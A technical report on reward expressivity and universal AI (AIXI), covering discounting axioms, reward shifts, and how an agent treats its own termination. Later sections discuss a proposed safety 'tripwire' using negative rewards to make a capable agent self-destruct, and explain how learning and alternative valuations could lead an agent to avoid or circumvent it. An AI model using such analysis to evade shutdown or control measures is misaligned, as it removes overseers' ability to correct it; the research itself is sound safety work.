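Patience doesn't help an agent recover from permanent mistakes. Suppose an agent must press one of two unmarked buttons and can't test them first. One button keeps the lamp on permanently, and the other destroys it. On average, the agent loses half the achievable value, however close γ is to 1.

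## Which goals a discounted reward sum can express, 2019 to 2023

Kosoy's agent can't perceive its reward, but its goal is still a discounted sum of one number per step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal can take a similar form. His reward hypothesis is that one can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. From 2019, several papers worked out which goals such a sum can express.

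The papers from 2019 to 2023 build on two older results about preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted sums over time. Under one of these, stationarity, if two futures begin with the same step, removing that step and moving the rest forward doesn't change which future is better.

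### A discount that depends on the state

Koopmans's axioms, like most later ones of this kind, assume that outcomes are certain. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for axioms that suit an agent whose actions have uncertain results. His agent ranks "prospects", each of which combines a starting state with a policy, and lotteries over prospects. What happened before the starting state may not affect the ranking. There are seven axioms:

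1. Asymmetry: if p is better than q, then q isn't better than p.
2. Negative transitivity: if p isn't better than q, and q isn't better than r, then p isn't better than r.
3. Independence: if p is better than q, then a chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than the same chance of q, with r otherwise.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some lottery between p and r is better than q, and another is worse.
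5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that lead to the same course of events from a state are equally good there.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after taking that action.
7. Horizon continuity: as n grows, the utility of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching.

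The first four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Together, the axioms imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is

U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π)],

where s′ is the next state. This looks like geometric discounting, except that each combination of state and action has its own factor.

The factor comes from the sixth axiom. Fix s and a. The utility of taking a and then following π must rank all policies π in the same way as their expected utility from the next state. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a constant and a positive factor. The constant is R(s, a) and the factor is γ(s, a), and nothing forces the factor to be the same everywhere. (Time consistency makes the weights geometric if they depend only on delay, but these weights also depend on what happens.)

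Pitis gives an example in which no fixed discount factor works. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

| Plan | Utility | Value with a fixed γ of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down immediately | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down after one step | 70 | 70 |
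| Start on the high path and jump down twice immediately | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

With a fixed γ, the first five utilities determine all the rewards. Each step along the middle path must earn a reward of 70 − 80γ, and each step along the high path must earn 60 − 70γ. The middle path earns 10(1−γ) more per step, so staying on it forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is. But the agent prefers staying on the high path, which has a utility of 50, to staying on the middle path, which has a utility of 0.

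Discount factors that vary between moves fit all seven rows. A step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and every other move has a factor of 0.9.

A factor may even exceed 1, as long as later rewards are still discounted in the long run. Suppose an agent tries to stay on the high path, but half the time it slips to the middle path and then jumps down. If the factor for the high path is 1.2, the plan's utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5·U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because each further step on the high path multiplies later rewards by 1.2 but is only half as likely as the step before.

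Pitis also proves that a fixed factor is enough to identify the best policy. For every γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to the best policy, and to any single action followed by the best policy:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)],

where U* is the utility of acting as well as possible afterwards. The right-hand column of the table uses these rewards. An agent that finds the best policy therefore behaves correctly with any γ. But an agent that has to choose between two worse plans may pick the wrong one, as the last two rows show.

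### Two rooms and two buttons

Pitis's rewards depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks such rewards can express, assuming an environment with finitely many states and a fixed γ. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found an environment and a task that no such reward function can express.

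The paper's main example has two states and two actions. Suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or a right button in each. Its policy chooses the button based only on which room it is in. The task is to press different buttons in the two rooms, so the only acceptable policies are "left, right" and "right, left".

Let x_L and x_R be the total discounted reward the agent gets in the first room if it always presses left or always presses right there, and let y_L and y_R be the same for the second room. The four policies have these values:

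| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | yes | x_L + y_R |
| right, left | yes | x_R + y_L |
| left, left | no | x_L + y_L |
| right, right | no | x_R + y_R |

The values of the two acceptable policies sum to x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R, and so do the values of the other two. So the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others, and if both are optimal, then all four policies are optimal.

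Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each configuration. They used linear programming, which efficiently finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. In nearly all configurations, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

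(In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result informally as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong. If there is only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.)

Abel and colleagues also found tasks that rewards can express in each of several environments, but not with the same reward function in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose the rewards in advance.

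### A fifth axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines goals as preferences among finite histories, so a goal doesn't depend on the environment. One policy is at least as good as another if the lottery over histories it produces is at least as good at every step from some point on. Abel and Ho consider this a natural way to compare policies, but only one of several.

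To von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, Bowling and colleagues add one they call temporal γ-indifference. Write x for a single transition, consisting of an observation and an action, and xh for the history that starts with x and continues with h. The axiom requires every transition x to have a factor γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for all histories h and h′,

u(xh) − u(xh′) = γ(x) · (u(h) − u(h′)).

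Putting x in front of two histories may therefore shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that doesn't depend on the histories.

Under the axiom, which is stated without utilities, a person is indifferent between two lotteries. One gives xh with probability 1/(1+γ(x)) and h′ otherwise, and the other gives xh′ with the same probability and h otherwise. If γ(x) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses, and the person doesn't mind whether x comes before h or h′.

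Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some utility function represents them and has the form

u(xh) = r(x) + γ(x) · u(h), with a utility of 0 for the empty history.

This follows from the axiom by taking h′ to be the empty history and defining r(x) as u(x). Geometric discounting is the special case in which every transition has the same factor, below 1.

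The two-button task violates the fifth axiom. In the second room, "right" is better than "left" if the agent chose "left" in the first room, but worse if it chose "right". The axiom rules out this reversal because its factor is never negative.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The fifth axiom is necessary only because the reward must depend on a single transition. If it may depend on the whole history, Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough. The reward for a transition is then the increase in utility it brings:

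r = u(hx) − u(h).

They caution that computing this reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer won't have. AIXI's environments can already give such rewards. Wyeth and Hutter point out that results about the reward hypothesis usually rest on assumptions that don't hold in AIXI's setting.

The two-button task is easy to express when the reward can depend on the agent's previous press. A reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from last time gives both acceptable policies a higher value than the other two.

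Pitis's cliff also stops being a problem. With a fixed γ of 0.9, the reward for staying on the high path can shrink at each step, from 25 to 25 × 0.5/0.9 = 13.9, then to 7.7 and so on. After discounting, these rewards become 25, 12.5, 6.25, …, which add up to 50. The same method works for any environment in which no factor exceeds the fixed γ.

A reward also cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, because they produce the same histories. Abel and colleagues give an example in which only one of two such policies is acceptable. Pitis's fifth axiom rules out preferring one such policy to the other.

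A discounted reward sum also cannot express goals that violate independence, since every expected sum of rewards satisfies it. Bowling and colleagues show that this rules out some goals that combine a reward with a constraint. Suppose a factory wants to maximise expected output, provided the expected number of accidents is at most 0.1. (The figures are invented.) Plan A has an output of 1 and no accidents. Plan B has an output of 2 but 0.2 expected accidents, so the factory prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the factory follows its chosen plan or closes for the day. With B, expected accidents fall to 0.1, which the constraint allows, and expected output is 1. With A, expected output is only 0.5, so the factory now prefers B.

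### The limit that geometric discounting adds

Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward isn't discounted. AIXI's rewards are bounded, and with geometric weights they count for less and less. The question is which utility functions on infinite histories have the form

u(ω) = c + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …,

where ω is an infinite history, c is a constant, and each reward r_t depends only on the first t steps of ω and lies between 0 and some limit R. The answer is that u has this form exactly when there is a constant C such that, for every t,

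|u(ω) − u(ω′)| ≤ C·γ^t whenever ω and ω′ agree up to step t.

What happens after step t may change the utility by at most C·γ^t. The derivation below is original to this report, but it uses the worst utility still possible after a given history, which also appears in Wyeth and Hutter's paper.

Suppose first that u has the required form. Two histories that agree up to step t have the same rewards up to that step. By the geometric bound, the later rewards add at least 0 and at most

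R·(γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …) = γ^t · Rγ/(1−γ).

The utilities therefore differ by at most C·γ^t, with C = Rγ/(1−γ).

Now suppose instead that the condition holds for some C. Let m_t be the worst-case utility after t steps, meaning the greatest lower bound of u over all infinite histories that begin with the first t steps of ω. Before the first step it is m_0, which is finite because the condition for t = 0 keeps all utilities within C of each other. Define the reward at step t as the rise in the worst-case utility, divided by the discount weight:

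r_t = (m_t − m_(t−1)) / γ^t.

These rewards have all the properties required:

1. They depend only on the first t steps, because m_t and m_(t−1) do.
2. They are never negative. Each step rules out some continuations and adds none, so the worst case can't get worse.
3. They are bounded. The worst-case utility m_t is at most u(ω), and by the condition m_(t−1) is at least u(ω) − C·γ^(t−1). The rise is therefore at most C·γ^(t−1), and the reward at most C/γ.
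4. They add up to u. In the sum γr_1 + … + γ^n·r_n, everything cancels except m_n − m_0. Since m_n lies between u(ω) − C·γ^n and u(ω), it approaches u(ω) as n grows. The full sum is therefore u(ω) − m_0, and c is m_0.

Dividing all the rewards by C/γ puts them in the range from 0 to 1 without changing how they rank policies. In any environment that never stops sending percepts, an agent that maximises these rewards has the same preferences as one that maximises u.

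If there are finitely many actions and percepts, and a program can compute u to any accuracy, then a program can also compute the rewards. Looking n steps further ahead determines m_t to within C·γ^(t+n). Such a goal can therefore be part of the environment, as in Legg and Hutter's framework, or part of a separate goal system.

### Goals that fade and goals that don't

The following table applies the condition to some simple goals. The third column gives the most that later events can change the utility if, after t steps, the lamp is still off or the vase is still intact.

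| Goal | Utility | Possible change after step t | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light the lamp soon | γ^n if it is first lit at step n, 0 if never | γ^(t+1) | yes |
| Keep the vase intact for long | 1 − γ^n if it breaks at step n, 1 if never | γ^(t+1) | yes |
| Light the lamp, with a slower loss of value | 1/n if it is first lit at step n, 0 if never | 1/(t+1) | no |
| Light the lamp at some point | 1 if it is ever lit, otherwise 0 | 1 | no |
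| Never break the vase | 1 if it never breaks, otherwise 0 | 1 | no |

For the first goal, the worst case is that the lamp is never lit, so the worst-case utility is 0 until the lamp comes on at step n and then rises to γ^n. Dividing this increase by the weight γ^n gives a single reward of 1 at step n.

For the second goal, the worst case is always that the vase breaks at the next step. Each step it stays intact raises the worst-case utility from 1 − γ^t to 1 − γ^(t+1). The penalty for breaking the vase therefore becomes a small reward of 1 − γ for every step it stays intact, and 0 from the moment it breaks.

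The fourth goal fails because lighting the lamp matters just as much at step 1,000 as at step 1. With γ = 0.95, the reward for it would have to be 169 at step 100 and about 2 × 10^22 at step 1,000. Choosing a γ closer to 1 doesn't help, since C·γ^t still eventually falls below 1. Rescaling the utility function doesn't help either, because it only changes C.

An agent with bounded rewards and geometric weights may still light the lamp, but it will make different trade-offs from an agent that only wants the lamp lit at some point. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for success, the first agent would rather try once now, with a 90% chance of success, than light the lamp with certainty 100 steps later. The second agent would wait, because waiting gives it a higher chance of success.

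Other ways of adding up rewards can express some of these goals. With Hutter's quadratic weights, a reward of 1 at every step from the first lighting onward expresses the third goal, because the weights from step n onward add up to 1/n. A single undiscounted reward of 1 expresses the fourth goal and makes the environment reward-summable.

No sum of non-negative rewards can express the last goal, with or without discounting. The rewards would have to add up to 1 more if the vase never breaks than if it does. After finitely many steps with the vase intact, the agent would already have collected more than half of this difference. Later rewards can't be negative, so if the vase then broke, the total would still be too high.

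Any bounded goal with a deadline meets the condition, because nothing after the deadline matters. If lighting the lamp is equally good at any step up to 1,000, the largest reward needed with γ = 0.95 is about 2 × 10^22. Scaling the rewards down to at most 1 reduces the reward for lighting the lamp at step 1 to about 5 × 10^(−23).

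## Reward ranges, death and utility over whole histories, from 2016

Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. The same is true of discounted rewards if the environment sends percepts forever, because adding c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c times the total discount weight. But AIXI's hypotheses include environments that may stop sending percepts, so adding a constant to every reward can turn an agent that avoids its own termination into one that seeks it.

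### Programs that may stop

Suppose a program sends a reward of 1 each time it finds another pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). If there are infinitely many pairs, the program sends percepts forever, but if there is a largest pair, it keeps searching after finding that pair and never sends anything again. Deciding whether the program stops sending percepts therefore requires settling the twin prime conjecture.

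No general method can answer every question of this kind, which is why AIXI's list keeps the programs that may stop. After a history h and an action a, the semimeasure loss of a hypothesis ν is

L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a).

If ν assigns probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest, its semimeasure loss is 0.2. The universal mixture averages over such hypotheses, so its probabilities also add up to less than 1.

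### A missing percept counts as zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying at the current step. A policy picks an action for each history that ends in a percept, so the agent can't act again if the next percept never comes.

Another way to model death is a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent if the reward in this death state is 0. For any environment μ that may stop, they construct an environment μ′ that never does:

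1. While the agent is alive, μ′ gives every ordinary percept the same probability as μ does.
2. It sends a special death percept, with a reward of 0, with a probability equal to the semimeasure loss of μ.
3. After the first death percept, it sends only death percepts.

Every policy has the same value in μ and μ′. A policy's value is the sum, over all steps, of each possible reward times its discount weight and its probability. The two sums differ only in the terms for the death percepts in μ′, which are zero because their reward is 0. An agent in μ therefore behaves as if death brought zero reward forever, although nobody specified a reward for death.

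This result uses the recursive definition of value, under which rewards count even if the percepts stop later. AIXI's original formula ignores runs that stop, which can lead to poor choices. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and another brings a reward of 0.01 and then zeros forever. The original formula gives the first action a value of 0, so the agent picks the second. Leike and Hutter prove that in such cases the agent can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward another policy would get.

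### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always brings a reward of 1. The risky action has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the next percept arrives, and otherwise brings a reward of 2. The discount weights are 2^(−t), which add up to 1.

Always taking the safe action has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risky action receives the percept at step t only if it has survived t times in a row, which has probability 2^(−t). Its value is

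2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

The safe policy is therefore better. Subtracting 2 from every reward reverses the ranking. The safe action then brings −1 at every step, for a value of −1. The risky action brings 0 if the agent survives, and death also counts as 0, so the risky policy has a value of 0.

The reversal happens because the constant c is added to the reward only at steps the agent survives to. A policy's value therefore changes by c times the sum of the weights of all steps, each multiplied by the probability of surviving to that step. This sum is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one.

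| Rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy | Risky policy if the environment never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without termination, the risky policy would be worth 1 more than the safe one in every row. With termination, the order changes while both rewards are still positive. For example, with rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, the risky policy is worth 0.47 and the safe one 0.4.

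Martin and colleagues prove that, if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that some action has a value other than 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can, because death's value of 0 is then higher than the value of staying alive. A designer can prevent a shift in rewards from changing the agent's behaviour by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts by the same amount. In the perilous environment, subtracting 2 from the reward for death as well gives the risky policy a value of −4/3, which is again below −1.

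Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. Such an agent would prefer death, so it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Other proposals for such a "tripwire" require someone to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a capable agent might find a way around it. Negative rewards would require no such condition. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

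### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. But it can never observe its own death, and this biases what it learns.

Any environment μ that may stop has a safe version in which the agent always survives. It is constructed by scaling up μ's probabilities for the next percept so that they add up to 1. If μ gives two percepts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the safe version gives them 0.625 and 0.375. Each percept's probability under μ is therefore 1 − L_μ times its probability under the safe version. By Bayes' rule, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of μ against the safe version by this factor, so the odds can only fall or stay the same.

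Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to the perilous environment, with rewards of 1 and 2, and 0.4 to its safe version. Always taking the risky action has an expected value of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent prefers it to the safe action. If the environment is in fact perilous, this action gives the agent a one-half chance of dying at every step. If the agent survives five steps, its probability for the perilous environment falls to about 4%, so it has even less reason to stop taking the risky action.

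Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 as it lives on, whatever the true chance is. The proof assumes that the true environment is computable. It shows that the total expected squared difference between the mixture's predictions and those of the safe version is finite, so the differences must vanish. (If the true risk is the same at every step, the agent is certain to die eventually, and the limit describes a history that almost surely never happens. The odds still shift in the same direction for as long as the agent survives.)

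This effect could also undermine the tripwire. Suppose an agent with negative rewards has found a method of self-destruction that works 1% of the time. After 500 failed attempts, the agent's odds that the method can work at all, against the safe version, are less than a hundredth of what they were. The agent might then give up on the method, although each attempt still has a 1% chance of success.

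An agent that avoids all risk doesn't become more confident in this way. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so μ and its safe version make the same predictions on the history it sees, and their odds stay the same. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive if it keeps taking the safe action, but still believes that jumping could kill it.

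### Reducing rewards to 0 and 1

The reward range also matters when a designer wants to simplify the rewards. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an agent needs any rewards other than 0 and 1. One method replaces a reward of r with a coin toss that gives 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so a reward of 0.7 becomes a 70% chance of 1. This preserves the expected reward at each step and the semimeasure loss.

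But the conversion can lose information. Catt describes an environment whose first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1. After a first reward of 0, every later reward is 1. After a first reward of 1/2, each later reward is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. After a first reward of 1, that probability is 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted sum of the later rewards is 10, 6.7 or 3.3, respectively. If a fixed rule turns the first reward into a single bit, at least two of the three cases produce the same bit, and no binary environment can give them different values.

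This problem doesn't arise if past rewards never help to predict later percepts. In that case, Catt proves, binary rewards can reproduce the exact value of every policy that ignores past rewards. This covers environments in which the agent always sees the current state. (Catt also includes environments with a finite number of hidden states, but this is too broad, because rewards can reveal which hidden state the agent is in. The example with three first rewards is itself an environment of this kind.)

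For a Bayesian learner such as AIXI, binary rewards are enough in a weaker sense. Catt shows that a universal mixture of binary-reward environments gives every converted history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the original environment gave the original history. This is because summing the probabilities of all the original histories that turn into the same binary history gives an environment with binary rewards, which the mixture already contains with positive weight. The learner's predictions therefore converge on those of the converted environment, but the learner can't recover information that the conversion removed.

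Catt notes a further exception for environments that may stop. Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1 have to be rescaled first, and the method used can change which policy is better. Dividing the perilous environment's rewards by 2 gives 1/2 and 1, and the coin toss turns the 1/2 into an even chance of 0 or 1. The safe policy is then worth 1/2 and the risky one 1/3, so the safe one is still better. Subtracting 1 instead gives rewards of 0 and 1 without a coin toss, but the safe policy is then worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the risky one is better. To avoid this, a designer can use the ends of the original range as the two rewards, or give death a special reward.

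Catt also considers sending each reward as a binary number, one digit per step. This keeps more information but requires different discount weights. If all digits had equal weight, 011 would be worth more than 100, although it is the smaller number. Catt therefore halves the weight from each digit to the next. With γ = 0.9 and three digits, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25, then 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, and so on. The weights still have a finite sum, but they rise at the start of each new reward, which violates a condition of Hutter's 2006 theorem on average reward.

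### Utilities for histories that end

If utility is the sum of rewards, the value of a history that ends is the total reward received so far. A general utility function can give such a history a different value. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI with a utility function u that assigns a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite. They believe they are the first to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for AIXI, although Hibbard, Mennen and others had made earlier proposals.

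A hypothesis ν and a policy π together determine a probability for every way the history might go. The probability that the history ends at a finite history x is the probability of reaching x times the semimeasure loss at x. These probabilities and those of the infinite histories add up to 1. The value of π is the ordinary expectation of the utility u under them, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value under the universal mixture.

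In the perilous environment, the risky policy receives exactly n percepts with probability 2^(−(n+1)). If u is the discounted reward so far, such a history has utility 2(1 − 2^(−n)), and the expected utility is again 2/3. But a designer could give the history a higher or lower utility because it ended.

Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, as Mennen did, to guarantee that a best policy exists, but their condition also covers histories that end. For any infinite history ω, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories, finite or infinite, that share its first n steps must both approach u(ω) as n grows.

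Continuity limits how a designer can treat death, because a history that ends very late must be worth nearly as much as one that never ends. This rules out a penalty of 1 for dying at any time but allows a penalty of 0.9^n for dying after n steps. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous, and so are some goals that geometric discounting can't express, such as a utility of 1/n for first lighting a lamp at step n.

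Wyeth and Hutter derive the existence of a best policy from continuity and from the fact that there are finitely many actions and percepts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any ε, there is a number n such that histories that agree for n steps differ in utility by at most ε. If there were no such n, one could follow the exceptions step by step along some infinite history, and u would not be continuous there.
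2. Two policies that agree for the first n steps therefore differ in value by at most ε.
3. Take a series of deterministic policies whose values approach the highest achievable level. Infinitely many of them choose the same first action. Infinitely many of these also respond in the same way to every possible first percept, and so on.
4. These shared choices define a policy that agrees with members of the series for as many steps as one likes. By step 2, its value is the highest achievable level.

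Step 1 also implies that a continuous utility function is bounded, which avoids the undefined expectations that de Blanc found for unbounded ones.

Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's example is essentially Mennen's button. The agent gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t for first acting at step t, so waiting one more step is always better. Continuity guarantees a best policy but is not always necessary for one. A utility of 1 for never breaking a vase is not continuous, yet if the agent can leave the vase alone, doing so is optimal.

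### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether semimeasure loss should count as death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with an agent's chance of dying. A program can stop for reasons unrelated to danger, such as running out of twin primes to output. Conversely, after a robot's camera is destroyed, a program may keep producing percepts forever, all of them black images.

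They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that a program that stops has merely failed to predict what comes next. The agent then has to consider every probability distribution over infinite histories that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. These distributions divide the missing probability among the possible continuations in different ways.

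To get a single number from this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a non-negative utility function, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees for a utility of at least b. With ordinary probabilities, this is the usual expectation. If some probability is missing after a history x, it counts towards "at least b" only if every continuation of x has a utility of at least b. The integral therefore values a history that stops at its worst possible continuation, and equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives.

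If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation is zero reward forever. The Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum is then the same as the recursive value. In the perilous environment, 0 is not a possible reward, so the worst continuation brings 1 at every step. This adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, for a total of 4/3, and makes it better than the safe one:

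| Possible rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, if stopping is death | Risky policy, if stopping is ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| −1, 0 (the same, minus 2) | −1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −2, −1, 0 (the same, minus 2) | −1 | 0 | −1.33 |

In the last column, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value by exactly 2, so it never changes which policy is better. The choice depends instead on the lowest reward that counts as possible, even if the environment never gives it. In the third row, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards is enough to make the agent prefer the safe action.

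Martin and colleagues' tripwire would not work for an agent that reasons this way. If its rewards lie between −1 and 0, it expects a reward of −1 forever once its percepts stop, so it has no reason to make them stop.

### What a program can approximate

The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. Suppose a program can approximate both the utility function and the probabilities of histories from below, meaning that its estimates rise towards the true values. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility function is also continuous and non-negative, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below, both for a given policy and for the best one. This works because finding more probability or a higher guaranteed utility can only raise the estimate.

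Approximating the value from below can fail if stopping means death and rewards can be negative, because finding additional probability that the agent survives to receive a reward of −1 lowers the estimate. If all rewards are 0 or below, a program can approximate the value from above but usually not from below.

Being able to approximate the value from below has a modest practical benefit. Leike and Hutter's proof that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable only needs estimates of the value that converge, even if they don't rise steadily. Approximation from below can help to prove that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on how strong a proof system AIXItl uses. But updating on new percepts can make the value impossible to approximate from below, because it involves dividing by a probability that a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent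 can avoid this division by maximising the undivided value of the histories that begin with what it has seen. Skipping the division doesn't change how policies rank, because the divisor is the same for all of them.

The general definition based on death lets a designer assign any utility consistent with continuity to a history that ends, while the Choquet integral always uses the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify this pessimism.

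They suggest looking for a well-founded way to redistribute the missing probability instead. Roughly, Solomonoff's method ignores programs that have stopped and scales up the predictions of the rest. Applying this to the perilous environment alone makes survival certain and gives the risky policy a value of 2, compared with 2/3 if stopping is death and 4/3 under the worst case. But there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the probability, let alone one that a program can approximate from below.
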